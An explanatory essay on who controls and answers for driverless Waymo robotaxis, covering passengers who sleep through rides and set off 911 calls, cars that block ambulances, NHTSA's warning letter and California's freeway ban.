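A passenger can start a robotaxi with a tap and may then do nothing for the rest of the trip. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute ride home from a party in Los Angeles. A Waymo assistant called to him through the car's speakers and finally dialled 911. Nearly an hour after the trip had ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*.

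The man in China who fooled his car with an imitation hand and slept through the trip was legally its driver, because the car needed a human to supervise it. Kasendar also slept through his trip, but he was not the driver and had done nothing wrong, because the car he was in did not need supervision. Both men had started their trips, so activation can't explain the difference.

The remote assistant in Los Angeles could see the passenger and speak to him but could not shake him awake. Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about unresponsive passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 per cent of the calls end with a trip to hospital.

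A taxi driver would do this job without calling anyone. Waymo's cars have no driver, so publicly paid firefighters now do some of the driver's work. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that this weakens the company's incentive to find its own solution. Waymo could station staff nearby, for instance, but that would cost money, and they would take longer to arrive than an ambulance when somebody really is having a heart attack.

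Staying awake doesn't give a passenger much more control. In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo in the San Francisco area when it drove through a construction zone while police pursued it. Slade saw the signs and the lights, and the car sped up. He remembered telling her, "We're done," according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential street. Slade saw and understood the danger, but as a passenger he had no way to drive the car out of it.

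Remote staff don't prevent collisions either. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica after she ran out between stopped vehicles. The car was travelling at 17 mph and had begun to brake, and her injuries were minor. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent in Novi phoned 911 afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. There was nothing for an agent to do before the impact. Only the software could have braked earlier or approached more slowly, so questions about the crash have to go to the people who designed it.

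### Cars in the way of ambulances

On March 1, 2026, a gunman in central Austin killed three people and injured 15. A Waymo car blocked the street as an ambulance tried to reach the scene, and the ambulance had to find another route. Within two minutes of arriving, a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage. Local officials said the delay did not significantly affect the response, the Texas Tribune reported.

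Nyholm asks who can take the car over, and by that test the officer was in charge. But the officer had no part in putting the car there and took it over only to clear up someone else's problem. According to Futurism, Waymo gave emergency workers the ability to disengage the system because they asked for it. The company does not want this to become the usual solution and prefers its cars to get out of the way by themselves. If it relied on the police, every stalled car would take an officer away from the emergency.

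After a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, people had to move more than 60 stranded Waymos, some of them blocking emergency crews. Waymo has trained over 35,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but each company has its own procedure. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in Arizona, told the Los Angeles Times that a firefighter with four minutes to reach a scene isn't going to research whose car is in the road and how to open it.

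Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers on July 8, 2026, about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares or smoke. Morrison rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare exceptions, and he noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) pointed out that the equivalent penalty for a company is unclear. California's notices to manufacturers, for example, carry no fine.

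The letter doesn't give the number of incidents NHTSA had counted or compare it with how often human drivers get in the way. Austin's public list of 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023 doesn't allow that comparison either, because the city has no matching list for other drivers. The list also mixes collisions with blocked lanes and ignored hand signals.

### Who can stop the whole fleet

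The people with the most power over a driverless car often make decisions about the whole fleet rather than any particular car. After a series of incidents in April and May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because they could drive into closed freeway construction zones at speed. It had no remedy ready, so it restricted freeway driving in the meantime, according to NHTSA's recall notice. Waymo later resumed freeway rides after making changes it believed would help.

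On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. On November 11, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its other markets, though no regulator there had ordered it to, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

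A year earlier, the school district in Austin had asked Waymo for a much smaller restriction, and Waymo had refused. The company was equally able to stop its cars both times, but in California an agency had the power to make it do so.

The California ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. While it works on a fix, the company is still testing its cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.
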